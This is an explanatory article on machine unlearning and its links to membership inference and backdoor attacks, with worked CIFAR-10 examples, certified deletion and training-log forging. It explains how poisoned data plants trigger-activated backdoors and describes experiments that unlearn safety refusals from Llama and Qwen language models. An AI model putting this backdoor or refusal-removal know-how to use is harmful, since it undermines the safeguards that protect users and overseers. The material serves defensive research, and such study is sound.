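# Machine unlearning and its relation to defences against membership inference and backdoor attacks

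## Machine unlearning, membership inference and backdoors: the basic ideas

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. This is needed, for example, when a person withdraws consent to the use of their photographs, or when an operator discovers that somebody has tampered with the training data. Membership inference and backdoor attacks, two related subjects in computer security, also concern the traces that training data leave in a model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark, usually by doctoring the training data.

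### How a model learns from its examples

The running example is a standard collection of pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks. The model learns from a training set of 50,000 pictures, 5,000 from each class. Developers keep the other 10,000 as a test set, to check how the model does on pictures it was not trained on.

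An image classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns a picture into ten probabilities, one for each class. The loss measures how bad that output is for one example. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99% for a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.01. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 5% it is 3.0.

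Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. The training program takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × sum of the gradients over the batch

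The learning rate is a small constant, and the program repeats the step many times. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that any sufficiently large network eventually reaches 100% accuracy on its training set this way. Being accurate on new pictures is the difficult part.

Training lowers the loss on a picture outside the training set only indirectly, to the extent that the picture resembles the training pictures. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that standard training typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on the training set even when test accuracy is much lower, and that networks usually fit mislabelled pictures too. If someone has labelled a picture of a truck "frog", no other picture in the set would lead the classifier to that label, so it can fit the example only by memorising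 it.

Feldman and Zhang also define the influence of a training example precisely. An example's influence on a picture is the share of models trained with the example that classify the picture correctly, minus the same share among models trained without it. Many models of each kind are needed because training involves chance. As an invented example, if 90% of the models trained with an odd photograph of a bird classify it correctly, and only 30% of the models trained without it do, the photograph's influence on itself is 0.6. This self-influence is their measure of memorisation.

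Measuring self-influence one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. A practical alternative is to train a few thousand models on random subsets and compare those that included a picture with those that did not. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, about 32% of the training examples had an estimated self-influence of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, against 2.6% for a random set of the same size. So a removal that works perfectly can still make a model slightly worse, because some memorised pictures are rare but genuine cases that help the model with similar rare pictures.

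### Removing 500 pictures

Suppose the operator of the CIFAR-10 classifier must remove the influence of 500 of the 50,000 training pictures. Those 500 are the forget set, and the other 49,500 are the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is called the retrained model, and it is the usual standard of comparison.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write A(D) for the model that a learning algorithm A produces from the full data D. They say unlearning should turn this model into one indistinguishable from A(Dᵣ), the model retrained on the retain set Dᵣ. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) require only that the result closely resemble the retrained model. Exact unlearning gives a model with the same distribution as the retrained model, and certified unlearning has a proven bound on the discrepancy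 between the two. Approximate unlearning updates the model with less computation but usually has no such proof.

Deleting the 500 files from the disk does very little, as Li and colleagues stress, because the model's parameters still hold patterns learned from those files. Retraining the model without the files removes their influence completely, but requires a full training run for each request.

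The retrained model still classifies most of the forget set correctly. Its training data include about 4,950 other cats, so a cat from the forget set is like any other new cat to it. If the model is right on 92% of new pictures, and the 500 are a random draw, it will classify about 460 of them correctly. An unlearned model that gets all 500 wrong is therefore far from matching the retrained model.

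Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, gave the field its name. They wanted systems to forget data for several reasons, including protecting privacy, removing training data polluted by attackers, and removing stray entries that spoil recommendations. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums, and an example can then be deleted by subtracting its terms from those sums. A detector of malicious JavaScript that took over a day to retrain could drop a polluted sample in under a second. The European Union's top court had issued its "right to be forgotten" ruling in 2014, and by that October Google had removed more than 170,000 links to comply, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) followed on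 27 April 2016. Its Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), obliges whoever controls personal data to erase them "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among these grounds, and ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject* notes exceptions for legal obligations, public interest and free expression. The article's opening clause concerns personal data and does not mention trained models, but researchers such as Li and colleagues take the right to extend to a model's parameters.

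### Membership inference as a game

Revealing that a record was in a training set can itself cause harm. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game, and Carlini and colleagues use a close variant. A challenger draws a training set of pictures, trains a model on it and flips a coin in secret. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a random picture from the training set (a member), and if it lands tails, a fresh picture from the same source (a non-member). The attacker receives the picture with its correct label, may query the model and draw further pictures from the source, and then has to guess how the coin landed.

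Because an attacker who guesses at random is right half the time, Yeom and colleagues score attackers by their advantage, which is twice the probability of being right, minus one. This equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the attacker calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members it calls members).

The simplest attack uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker calls a picture a member whenever its loss is below some threshold. Here are eight pictures with invented losses and a threshold of 0.3.

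| Picture | In the training set? | Loss | Attacker's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | yes | 0.02 | member |
| Truck | yes | 0.05 | member |
| Ship | yes | 0.10 | member |
| Cat, half hidden | yes | 0.90 | non-member |
| Horse | no | 0.01 | member |
| Deer | no | 0.15 | member |
| Bird | no | 0.70 | non-member |
| Dog | no | 2.10 | non-member |

The attacker correctly identifies three of the four members and wrongly flags two of the four non-members, so five of its eight guesses are correct and its advantage is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Despite this advantage, no threshold lets it flag a member without also flagging the horse, a non-member, because the horse has the lowest loss in the table.

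Real classifiers show the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept the other half as non-members. The loss threshold was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident of having found members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it correctly labelled every picture a non-member. A single threshold ignores that some pictures are harder to classify than others, and later attacks set a separate rule for each example. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, a recent paper, lists the loss threshold among the early methods.

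According to the same 2026 paper, an attack with such per-example rules is the state of the art if the attacker can train enough comparison models.

Yeom and colleagues tie membership inference to overfitting, which they define as the gap between the average loss on new examples and the average loss on training examples. An even cruder attack than the loss threshold calls a picture a member whenever the classifier labels it correctly. Its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap was 8% for the classifier of Carlini and colleagues, so this attack would have an advantage of 0.08, against about 0.20 for the loss threshold. Overfitting is therefore enough to make an attack possible, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training procedure that leaks membership almost perfectly to anyone with a secret key while hardly changing the model's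 ordinary accuracy, so a small accuracy gap does not prove that the members are hidden.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early demonstration of a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs was within 1% of a clean classifier's, but it classified stop signs with a special sticker as speed limit signs. The sticker is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants.

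To plant a backdoor in the running example, an attacker could stamp a small white square in a corner of 500 of the 50,000 training pictures and relabel them all "ship". Gradient descent lowers the loss on these poisoned examples just as it does on the rest, and since the square is what they have in common, the classifier learns to associate it with "ship".

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. The CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 pictures that do not show ships. If a tester stamps the square on all of them and the classifier labels 8,550 as ships, the attack success rate is 95%. (The result is again invented.) A clean classifier would also mistake a few stamped pictures for ships, so the target after a removal is the retrained model's rate, which need not be zero.

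An ordinary accuracy test does not catch the backdoor, because the test pictures carry no square. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it once it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data. Further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor either. When they adapted their classifier from American to Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

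### What the three tasks share

The 500 pictures in the running case may be photographs whose owners want them removed or an attacker's poisoned examples. In both cases, the operator has to deal with their influence on the model. Membership inference, backdoors and unlearning can all be described in terms of influence, in the sense of Feldman and Zhang. A membership attacker looks for signs that training on an example changed the model's output on that same example, such as a lower loss than it would otherwise have. A backdoor is the joint influence of the poisoned examples on the model's output for every input that carries the trigger. Unlearning aims to cancel the forget set's influence on the model's outputs, both for the forget set and for all other inputs.

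The remedies also overlap, because each can work by changing the loss on chosen examples. Gradient ascent changes the minus sign in the gradient descent formula to a plus, so that each step raises the loss on the batch. On the forget set, this undoes some of the fit. A defender against membership inference can use loss relaxation, which trains towards a loss somewhat above zero and uses ascent steps when the loss falls below that level, so that members stand out less. To counter the white-square backdoor, a defender can raise the loss on stamped pictures with the label "ship".

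How far unlearning should raise an example's loss depends on the task. If the frog in the table would have a loss of 0.15 in the retrained model, unlearning should raise its loss from 0.02 to about 0.15. A loss of 3.0 would be too high, and an attacker who knows roughly what loss such frogs normally have could pick this one out. For a stamped frog labelled "ship", however, the defender wants a high loss, because a clean classifier would give "ship" a low probability.

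### Four relations between attacks and unlearning

Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure is Forgetting?*, sorted 32 papers from 2020 to 2025 by how they relate attacks to unlearning. They found four relations: an attack can threaten unlearning, unlearning can counter an attack, an attack can be used to evaluate an unlearning method, and an attack can be used to verify a deletion. Backdoor attacks appear in all four relations, and membership inference appears in three.

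Deleting data from a model can give an attacker openings. Someone who can query the model before and after a deletion can compare the outputs, and one study in the survey found that this exposes membership more accurately than classical attacks do. An attacker can also plant poisoned examples alongside camouflage examples that keep the backdoor dormant, then activate it by asking the operator to delete the camouflage.

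Many papers use unlearning to defend against backdoors. BAERASER, for instance, uses gradient ascent to erase trigger patterns from a model. Shafi K. P. and colleagues list no paper that uses unlearning to defend against membership inference. That probably reflects which papers they selected, since Li and colleagues do mention this defence, in which the operator unlearns the examples that an attacker is targeting.

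Membership inference is the most common measure of unlearning in the survey, used in eleven papers. Developers run the attack on the forget set and expect it to succeed less often after unlearning than before. Others plant a backdoor, unlearn the poisoned examples and measure how far the attack success rate drops. Membership inference is a reliable measure only if the attack is strong. A loss threshold can confidently identify hardly any members even before unlearning, so its failure afterwards is weak evidence of removal.

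Verification lets users who have no reason to trust the provider test whether it deleted their data. Before handing over their pictures, users add a private trigger to them and assign them a target label. After requesting deletion, they query the service with the trigger. If the backdoor still works, the provider has not removed the data. If it no longer works, Shafi K. P. and colleagues regard the deletion as confirmed, but the test does not prove this, because a provider could have disabled the trigger and left the rest of the pictures' influence in place.

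## Deciding what counts as removed

Before choosing a method, an operator must decide how the model should behave after the removal. As the frog examples above showed, a private record should then have an ordinary loss and a poisoned example a high one. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, likewise argue that what counts as forgetting depends on the application. The table compares these two cases with a membership defence, which leaves the training set unchanged.

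| Task | Desired end state | Who knows the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a private record | The record looks like unseen data to the model | The operator knows all of it, because the person's request specifies the record |
| Defending against membership inference | All training data look unseen | There is no forget set; the operator knows the whole training set, and the attacker is trying to learn who is in it |
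| Erasing a backdoor | An input with the trigger receives its true label | The attacker knows every poisoned example; the operator has often found only some of them |

A membership defence such as *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) is meant to make the losses of members and non-members hard to tell apart without lowering the model's accuracy. The training examples still shape the model, and the defence only hides the effect of membership on the loss. Retraining the model without one picture does not achieve this, because it would leave the other 49,999 members as exposed as before.

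A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a backdoor has been removed. If a model used to label a frog stamped with a white square as "ship" and now labels it "truck", the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the share of affected inputs that the model labels correctly, and *Potion* (2024) uses the same measure for inputs with a trigger.

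The third column of the table can change the standard of comparison. Suppose an attacker poisoned 500 of the 50,000 pictures and the operator has found 400 of them. A model retrained on the remaining 49,600 pictures still trains on 100 stamped pictures labelled "ship", and can learn the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the bad examples did not remove the harm. The retrained model is the right standard for a backdoor only when the operator has found all the poison. Nobody needs to conceal that the poisoned pictures were once in the training set, so the privacy tests for a deleted record do not matter here.

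### Why low accuracy on the forget set is the wrong goal

A retrained model still classifies most of a randomly chosen forget set correctly, as the example of the 500 pictures showed, so a large drop in accuracy there is no sign of success. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put a number on this. Write |F| for the number of examples in the forget set and e for some gap in accuracy. The probability that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by at least e is at most

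2 exp(−2 |F| e²)

The bound holds because randomly chosen forgotten pictures are like any other new pictures to the retrained model. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that after random deletion, the retrained model's expected accuracy on the forget set equals its accuracy on new data. Whether the model classifies each forgotten picture correctly is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the bound limits how far the average of many tosses can stray from its expected value.

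For a gap of five percentage points (e = 0.05) and 500 examples, the bound is 2 exp(−2.5), or about 0.16. With 1,000 examples it is 2 exp(−5), or about 0.013. With 100 examples it is above 1 and therefore useless. The bound is loose because it must hold for a classifier of any accuracy. For a classifier that is right 92% of the time, the chance of a five-point gap on 500 examples is well below one in a thousand under the binomial distribution.

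Even by the generous bound, a gap of ten points on 500 examples has a probability below one in 10,000. If the retrained model scores 92% on new pictures, it will almost certainly score above 82% on the forget set. An unlearned model that scores 40% there behaves differently from the retrained model, and its unusually high error could reveal which pictures were deleted. Gradient ascent often has this result. To set the target without retraining, Kurmanji and colleagues suggest collecting held-out pictures with the same mix of classes as the forget set and using the model's error on them as the target.

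The bound depends on the forget set being random. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) contrasts random deletion with two other cases. If the operator deletes a whole class, such as all 5,000 ships, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set should be close to zero, because "ship" was never a correct answer in its training. If the forget set consists of pictures that the original model got wrong, the retrained model's behaviour on them is unpredictable. Real requests can fall anywhere between these cases. A photographer who withdraws 500 pictures of rare birds has not chosen a random sample, and the retrained model might do much worse on them than on the average test picture.

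### Equivalence to retraining

Matching a retrained model's accuracy does not establish removal. The unlearned and retrained models might both classify 460 of the 500 pictures correctly but get a different 40 wrong. The unlearned model might also be far more confident on the pictures it gets right, a difference that membership attackers look for.

Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two retraining runs on the same retain set give different parameters and somewhat different predictions. The operator therefore can't judge unlearning simply by checking whether the unlearned model is identical to a retrained one. Equivalence to retraining instead means that unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls a deletion that achieves this "exact in distribution".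 For example, if 70% of retraining runs give a model that recognises a certain half-hidden cat, then 70% of the runs that train on everything and afterwards unlearn must do so too, and the same must hold for every other property of the model.

Certified unlearning allows a small discrepancy. In the definition that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, two small numbers ε and δ set its size. For every set S of possible models,

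P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(reference model is in S) + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 10% of the reference models have can occur in no fewer than about 9% and no more than about 11% of the unlearned models. The guarantee has to cover every possible forget set. The reference model, however, need not come from the operator's usual training procedure. Any procedure that uses only the retain set will do, so a certificate may compare the unlearned model with something other than ordinary retraining.

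Comparing the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained ones requires many models of each kind. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, which is more computation than most operators would accept for a single request. The check is even harder for outsiders, who have no retrained models to compare with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable for similar reasons.

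### Why parameters alone cannot prove removal

Usually the owner of a single finished model wants to show that the removal took place. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the owner cannot show this from the model's parameters, because training with or without an example can produce the same parameters.

Thudi and colleagues imagine a model owner who keeps a training log that records the parameters after each step and the batch of examples used in that step. A verifier can repeat any step from the log and check that it produces the next set of parameters. Different computers round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate a small mismatch. When the owner has to remove a picture of a frog, the owner finds every batch in the log that contained the picture and replaces it with a batch that doesn't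 contain it but has almost the same average gradient. Every step still passes the check. The log now supports the claim that the model never trained on the picture, although the owner has not changed any parameters. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

Such replacement batches exist because averaging evens out the differences between examples. If the update from a single example has variance σ², the update from a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. The probability that a batch's update lies at least ε from the mean update is at most σ²/(bε²), where ε is now a distance between parameters. Two large batches from the same source therefore produce nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability of a successful forgery approaches one as the batches grow. The proof assumes training by gradient descent on batches, examples drawn independently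 from one source, and logs of limited number and length. They also let the owner choose the batch size and draw new examples without limit, to make a forgery possible for almost any dataset. In a small experiment with a simple network trained on handwritten digits, they tried many random batches of 1,000 digits and kept the best, which reduced the mismatch to about one millionth.

Whether a millionth is small enough depends on how large honest rounding errors are. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the measured mismatch from existing forging methods was often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. A verifier can therefore catch such forgeries by setting a tighter tolerance. The paper also discusses a stricter proposal, by Baluta and colleagues, to accept no mismatch at all. Existing forging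 methods cannot meet that standard, but neither can an honest owner who no longer has access to the original hardware and software.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reply mathematically, for linear regression and one-layer networks. They show that the examples whose gradient matches a given gradient within a tolerance fill only a tiny volume of the space of possible examples, and that this volume shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance. A forger would have to use strange examples, which a statistical test might detect. This result is compatible with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, who fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues fix the problem and let the tolerance shrink.

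These replies make forging a log risky, but they all assume there is a log to inspect. Someone who has only the final parameters cannot repeat any step, so the original argument still holds in that case. Approximate methods may still remove the data's influence, but being close to some model that could have come from the retain set does not prove it. The evidence has to concern the procedure the owner ran. Thudi and colleagues apply this to certified unlearning as well. Its guarantee is rigorous, but someone still has to check that the owner used the certified procedure. They see promise in cryptographic proofs of computation, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) builds such a system with countermeasures against two known forging methods. Such a proof would show which examples went into a calculation, but by itself it would not stop an owner from using a forged batch.

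### When the order of training matters

A second argument concerns whether certain methods can reach the retrained model at all. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines equivalence more simply, requiring that the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models differ by no more than a set amount on average. The paper considers models trained in stages, as when developers train language models first on general text and then on instructions, facts or safety rules. It assumes that the unlearning method uses only gradients computed on the forget set and takes no account of the order of the stages.

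Two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders start unlearning with slightly different parameters. For linear regression with more parameters than data, Yu and colleagues show that each step of gradient ascent enlarges the part of this difference that affects predictions on the forget set. After enough steps, the squared gap between the two models' predictions exceeds a bound that grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)² per step, where ρ is a positive number that depends on the step size, the forget set and the initial difference. If ρ is 0.1, fifty steps multiply the bound by nearly 14,000. Two models that far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model, so gradient ascent must fail for at least one of them.

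The assumption of a single target is the weak point. An operator who knows the order of the stages could define the retrained model as one that goes through the remaining stages in the same order, which would give each model its own target. Because the targets are fixed while the models move further apart, at least one model would still miss its target eventually, but after a short run of gradient ascent they might all be on target. Long runs ruin a model anyway, so the first few steps are what matter in practice.

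Yu and colleagues tested unlearning on Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets, varying where the dataset of safety refusals came in the sequence, and then unlearned the refusals. The models diverged within a few steps of unlearning. For the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the refusals had come first in training, but by only 0.18 when they had come last. The damage to accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20% with the order.

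The experiments compare unlearned models only with one another, so they do not show how far any of them was from a retrained model. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods. Their argument does not cover the CIFAR-10 classifier either, because it was trained in one stage on shuffled pictures. For a language model whose training history is unknown, their results are still a strong reason not to expect ascent on the forget set alone to produce the equivalent of a retrained model.

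### Removing influence and removing knowledge

Equivalence to retraining concerns the influence of particular examples, but people who ask for removal often want a fact removed from the model. Thudi and colleagues compare a trained model to a castle built from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle standing. Similarly, if a training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the same thing from the other. Each copy therefore has a self-influence near zero by the measure introduced earlier.

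The difference between removing a page's influence and removing the information in it matters most for language models. Suppose three web pages in the training data give a woman's home address, and the forget set contains one of them. A model retrained without that page would still learn the address from the other two. An unlearned model that outputs the address may therefore have fully removed the page's influence without protecting the woman's privacy.

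An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that the goals of removing a behaviour and matching a retrained model can lead to opposite verdicts. They taught a language model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, and then used gradient ascent on one of the wordings. They did this with six orders of training. In four of them, only the targeted wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, both wordings did, which they call deep forgetting. Superficial forgetting is a failure for a developer who wants the unsafe answers gone, but it is closer than deep forgetting to the result of retraining without the targeted wording, since the retrained model would still have trained on the other one.

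Deleting a whole class does not remove all information about it either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine networks with probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal signals as input. Even in a network trained without the deleted class, a probe can still pick out members of that class, because they resemble classes the network was trained on. Someone who wants to remove a fact or concept must therefore either put every example that teaches it into the forget set or aim to suppress it in the model's output. In the second case, the retrained model is no longer the standard for comparison, because it may also contain the fact.

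### What regulators have asked of trained models

Data protection authorities have assessed trained models by what someone could extract from them. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry an insignificant likelihood that personal data about the people in its training set could be extracted from it or obtained through queries. The board's list of relevant evidence includes tests of resistance to membership inference. This standard is closer to the goal of a membership defence than to equivalence with retraining, because it concerns everybody in the training set. The board accepts that an authority may order a developer that has used personal data unlawfully to delete the dataset or the model itself, if that is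 proportionate.

In 2021 the United States Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Neither authority made similarity to a retrained model the legal test for removal.

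## Removing data with a guarantee: retraining, sharding and certified deletion

Full retraining gives the strongest guarantee, and it is practical for a small model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) report that retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier without one of its classes took 46 minutes. The computing time becomes a problem when the model is large or requests keep arriving, although the operator can collect several requests and retrain once.

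Retraining is exact only if it repeats every step that used the deleted data. If the operator chose a training setting by comparing accuracy on held-out pictures, and one of those pictures must now be deleted, the choice may have depended on that picture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat such choices as part of training and check them again after each deletion.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in a paper also called *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the model each picture can affect. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has to be in place before the first training run. The operator divides the training set at random into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models then vote on how to classify each new picture. To delete a picture from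 the training set, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

With ten shards, each model trains on 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Removing one picture means retraining one model on 4,999 pictures, about a tenth of the cost of a full run. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on N pictures in S shards, and the operator handles them together, the expected number of pictures to retrain on is

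N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that a given shard contains at least one deleted picture. For 50 deletions it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If the operator handles all 50 together, it retrains on about 49,690 pictures, against 49,950 for full retraining, so sharding saves almost nothing. Handling the requests one at a time would take a tenth of a run each, or five full runs in total.

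Bourtoule and colleagues put the method's limit at about three requests per shard, and argue that this is enough in practice because real requests concern roughly one record in a million. If the 500 pictures in the running case were scattered, they would affect every shard. If they all came from one photographer whose work the operator had kept in a single shard, removing them would take a tenth of a training run. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, but warn that this could make the predictions less fair.

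Saving checkpoints further reduces the computation needed for retraining. The operator divides each shard into slices, trains on the first slice and saves the parameters, then adds the next slice and trains again, repeating this until all the slices are included. To delete a picture from the seventh slice, the operator restarts from the parameters saved after the sixth. On average this saves at most a third of the computation needed to train on the shard, because later stages use more data and every deletion requires repeating the last stage. The operator also has to store every checkpoint.

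Sharding can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of pictures with the correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting from a network trained on public data reduces the loss of accuracy. With ten shards, the loss was about four points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

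### Deleting by formula

For some simple models, a formula gives the retrained parameters directly. Take a model with a single parameter w, trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(w − x)² for each number x. The best w is their average, 5. To delete the 9, the operator needs its gradient at the current parameter, 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature of the remaining loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. Each remaining number contributes 1 to the curvature, so it is 2. The update is

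new parameter = old parameter + gradient of the deleted example ÷ curvature of the remaining loss

and gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. This update is a Newton step. At the old minimum the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so taking one away leaves a slope, and the curvature determines how far off the new minimum lies. With many parameters the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the operator multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing.

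The curvature has to come from the retain set. Suppose the model is the average of its training data, and that average is 5. Deleting a 9 leaves an average of 3 if the data had three numbers, but leaves 1 if the data were just 1 and 9. Someone who knows only the model and the deleted number cannot tell whether the new average should be 3 or 1. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove that no useful method with access to only the model and the forget set can guarantee deletion for every dataset.

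For linear models with squared-error loss, the Newton step is exact for any number of parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the last layer of an image classifier whose other layers stay fixed. Deletion was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining that layer, compared with 4 to 14 times faster for SISA. When the fixed layers came from a public pretrained network, the classifier reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covers only the images used to train the last layer. When hand-designed filters replaced the pretrained network, the guarantee covers every parameter, but accuracy was 49%.

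Computers round numbers, so errors can build up even when the deletion formula is exact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* that after many deletions, a model can solve the operator's stored equations perfectly and still be too far from the retrained model, because the stored equations have drifted. They propose checking the finished parameters against a bound on that distance before each release. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the parameters were still within a billionth of the retrained ones after 1,000 deletions in a row.

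### Certified deletion: hiding what is left

For other losses, a Newton step slightly misses the new minimum because the curvature changes along the way. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound on the slope that remains for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. After the step removes one of n examples, this slope is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

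Even a small trace of an example's influence can reveal that a model trained on it. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. The model puts a non-zero weight on that feature only if it has trained on the example, so a weight reduced from 1 to 0.001 still reveals that it has. This is why the definition of certified unlearning given earlier bounds probabilities instead of distances. ε limits the ratio between the probabilities for the unlearned and the reference model, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

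To meet this definition, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss when they first train the model. The term shifts the minimum by an amount that no outsider knows, so an observer cannot tell a small leftover slope from a slightly different random term. The noise also sets a budget. After each deletion the operator adds a bound on the new remainder to a running total, and when the total exceeds

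σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

the operator has to retrain from scratch. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 0.23σ. More noise allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. Unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits, use up more of the budget, and attackers can choose requests that exhaust it early.

Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network they treated as public. Removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining, but supporting more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when the number of parameters grows with the number of examples, one Newton step is not enough even for a single deletion. A second step greatly reduces the noise required.

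The certificate concerns an observer who sees only the new model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) shows that at the usual settings of ε and δ, someone who also has the original model can often tell a model produced by certified removal from a retrained one. The unlearned model tends to stay closer to the original than the retrained model does.

### Certified deletion for neural networks

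The Newton method relies on a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and a retrained network may settle in a different one from the original. The curvature can also be zero or negative, and a Newton step may then lead away from any minimum. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since a network with a million parameters has one with a trillion entries. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a Newton-style method on a network, they found its behaviour was far from what a useful certificate would allow.

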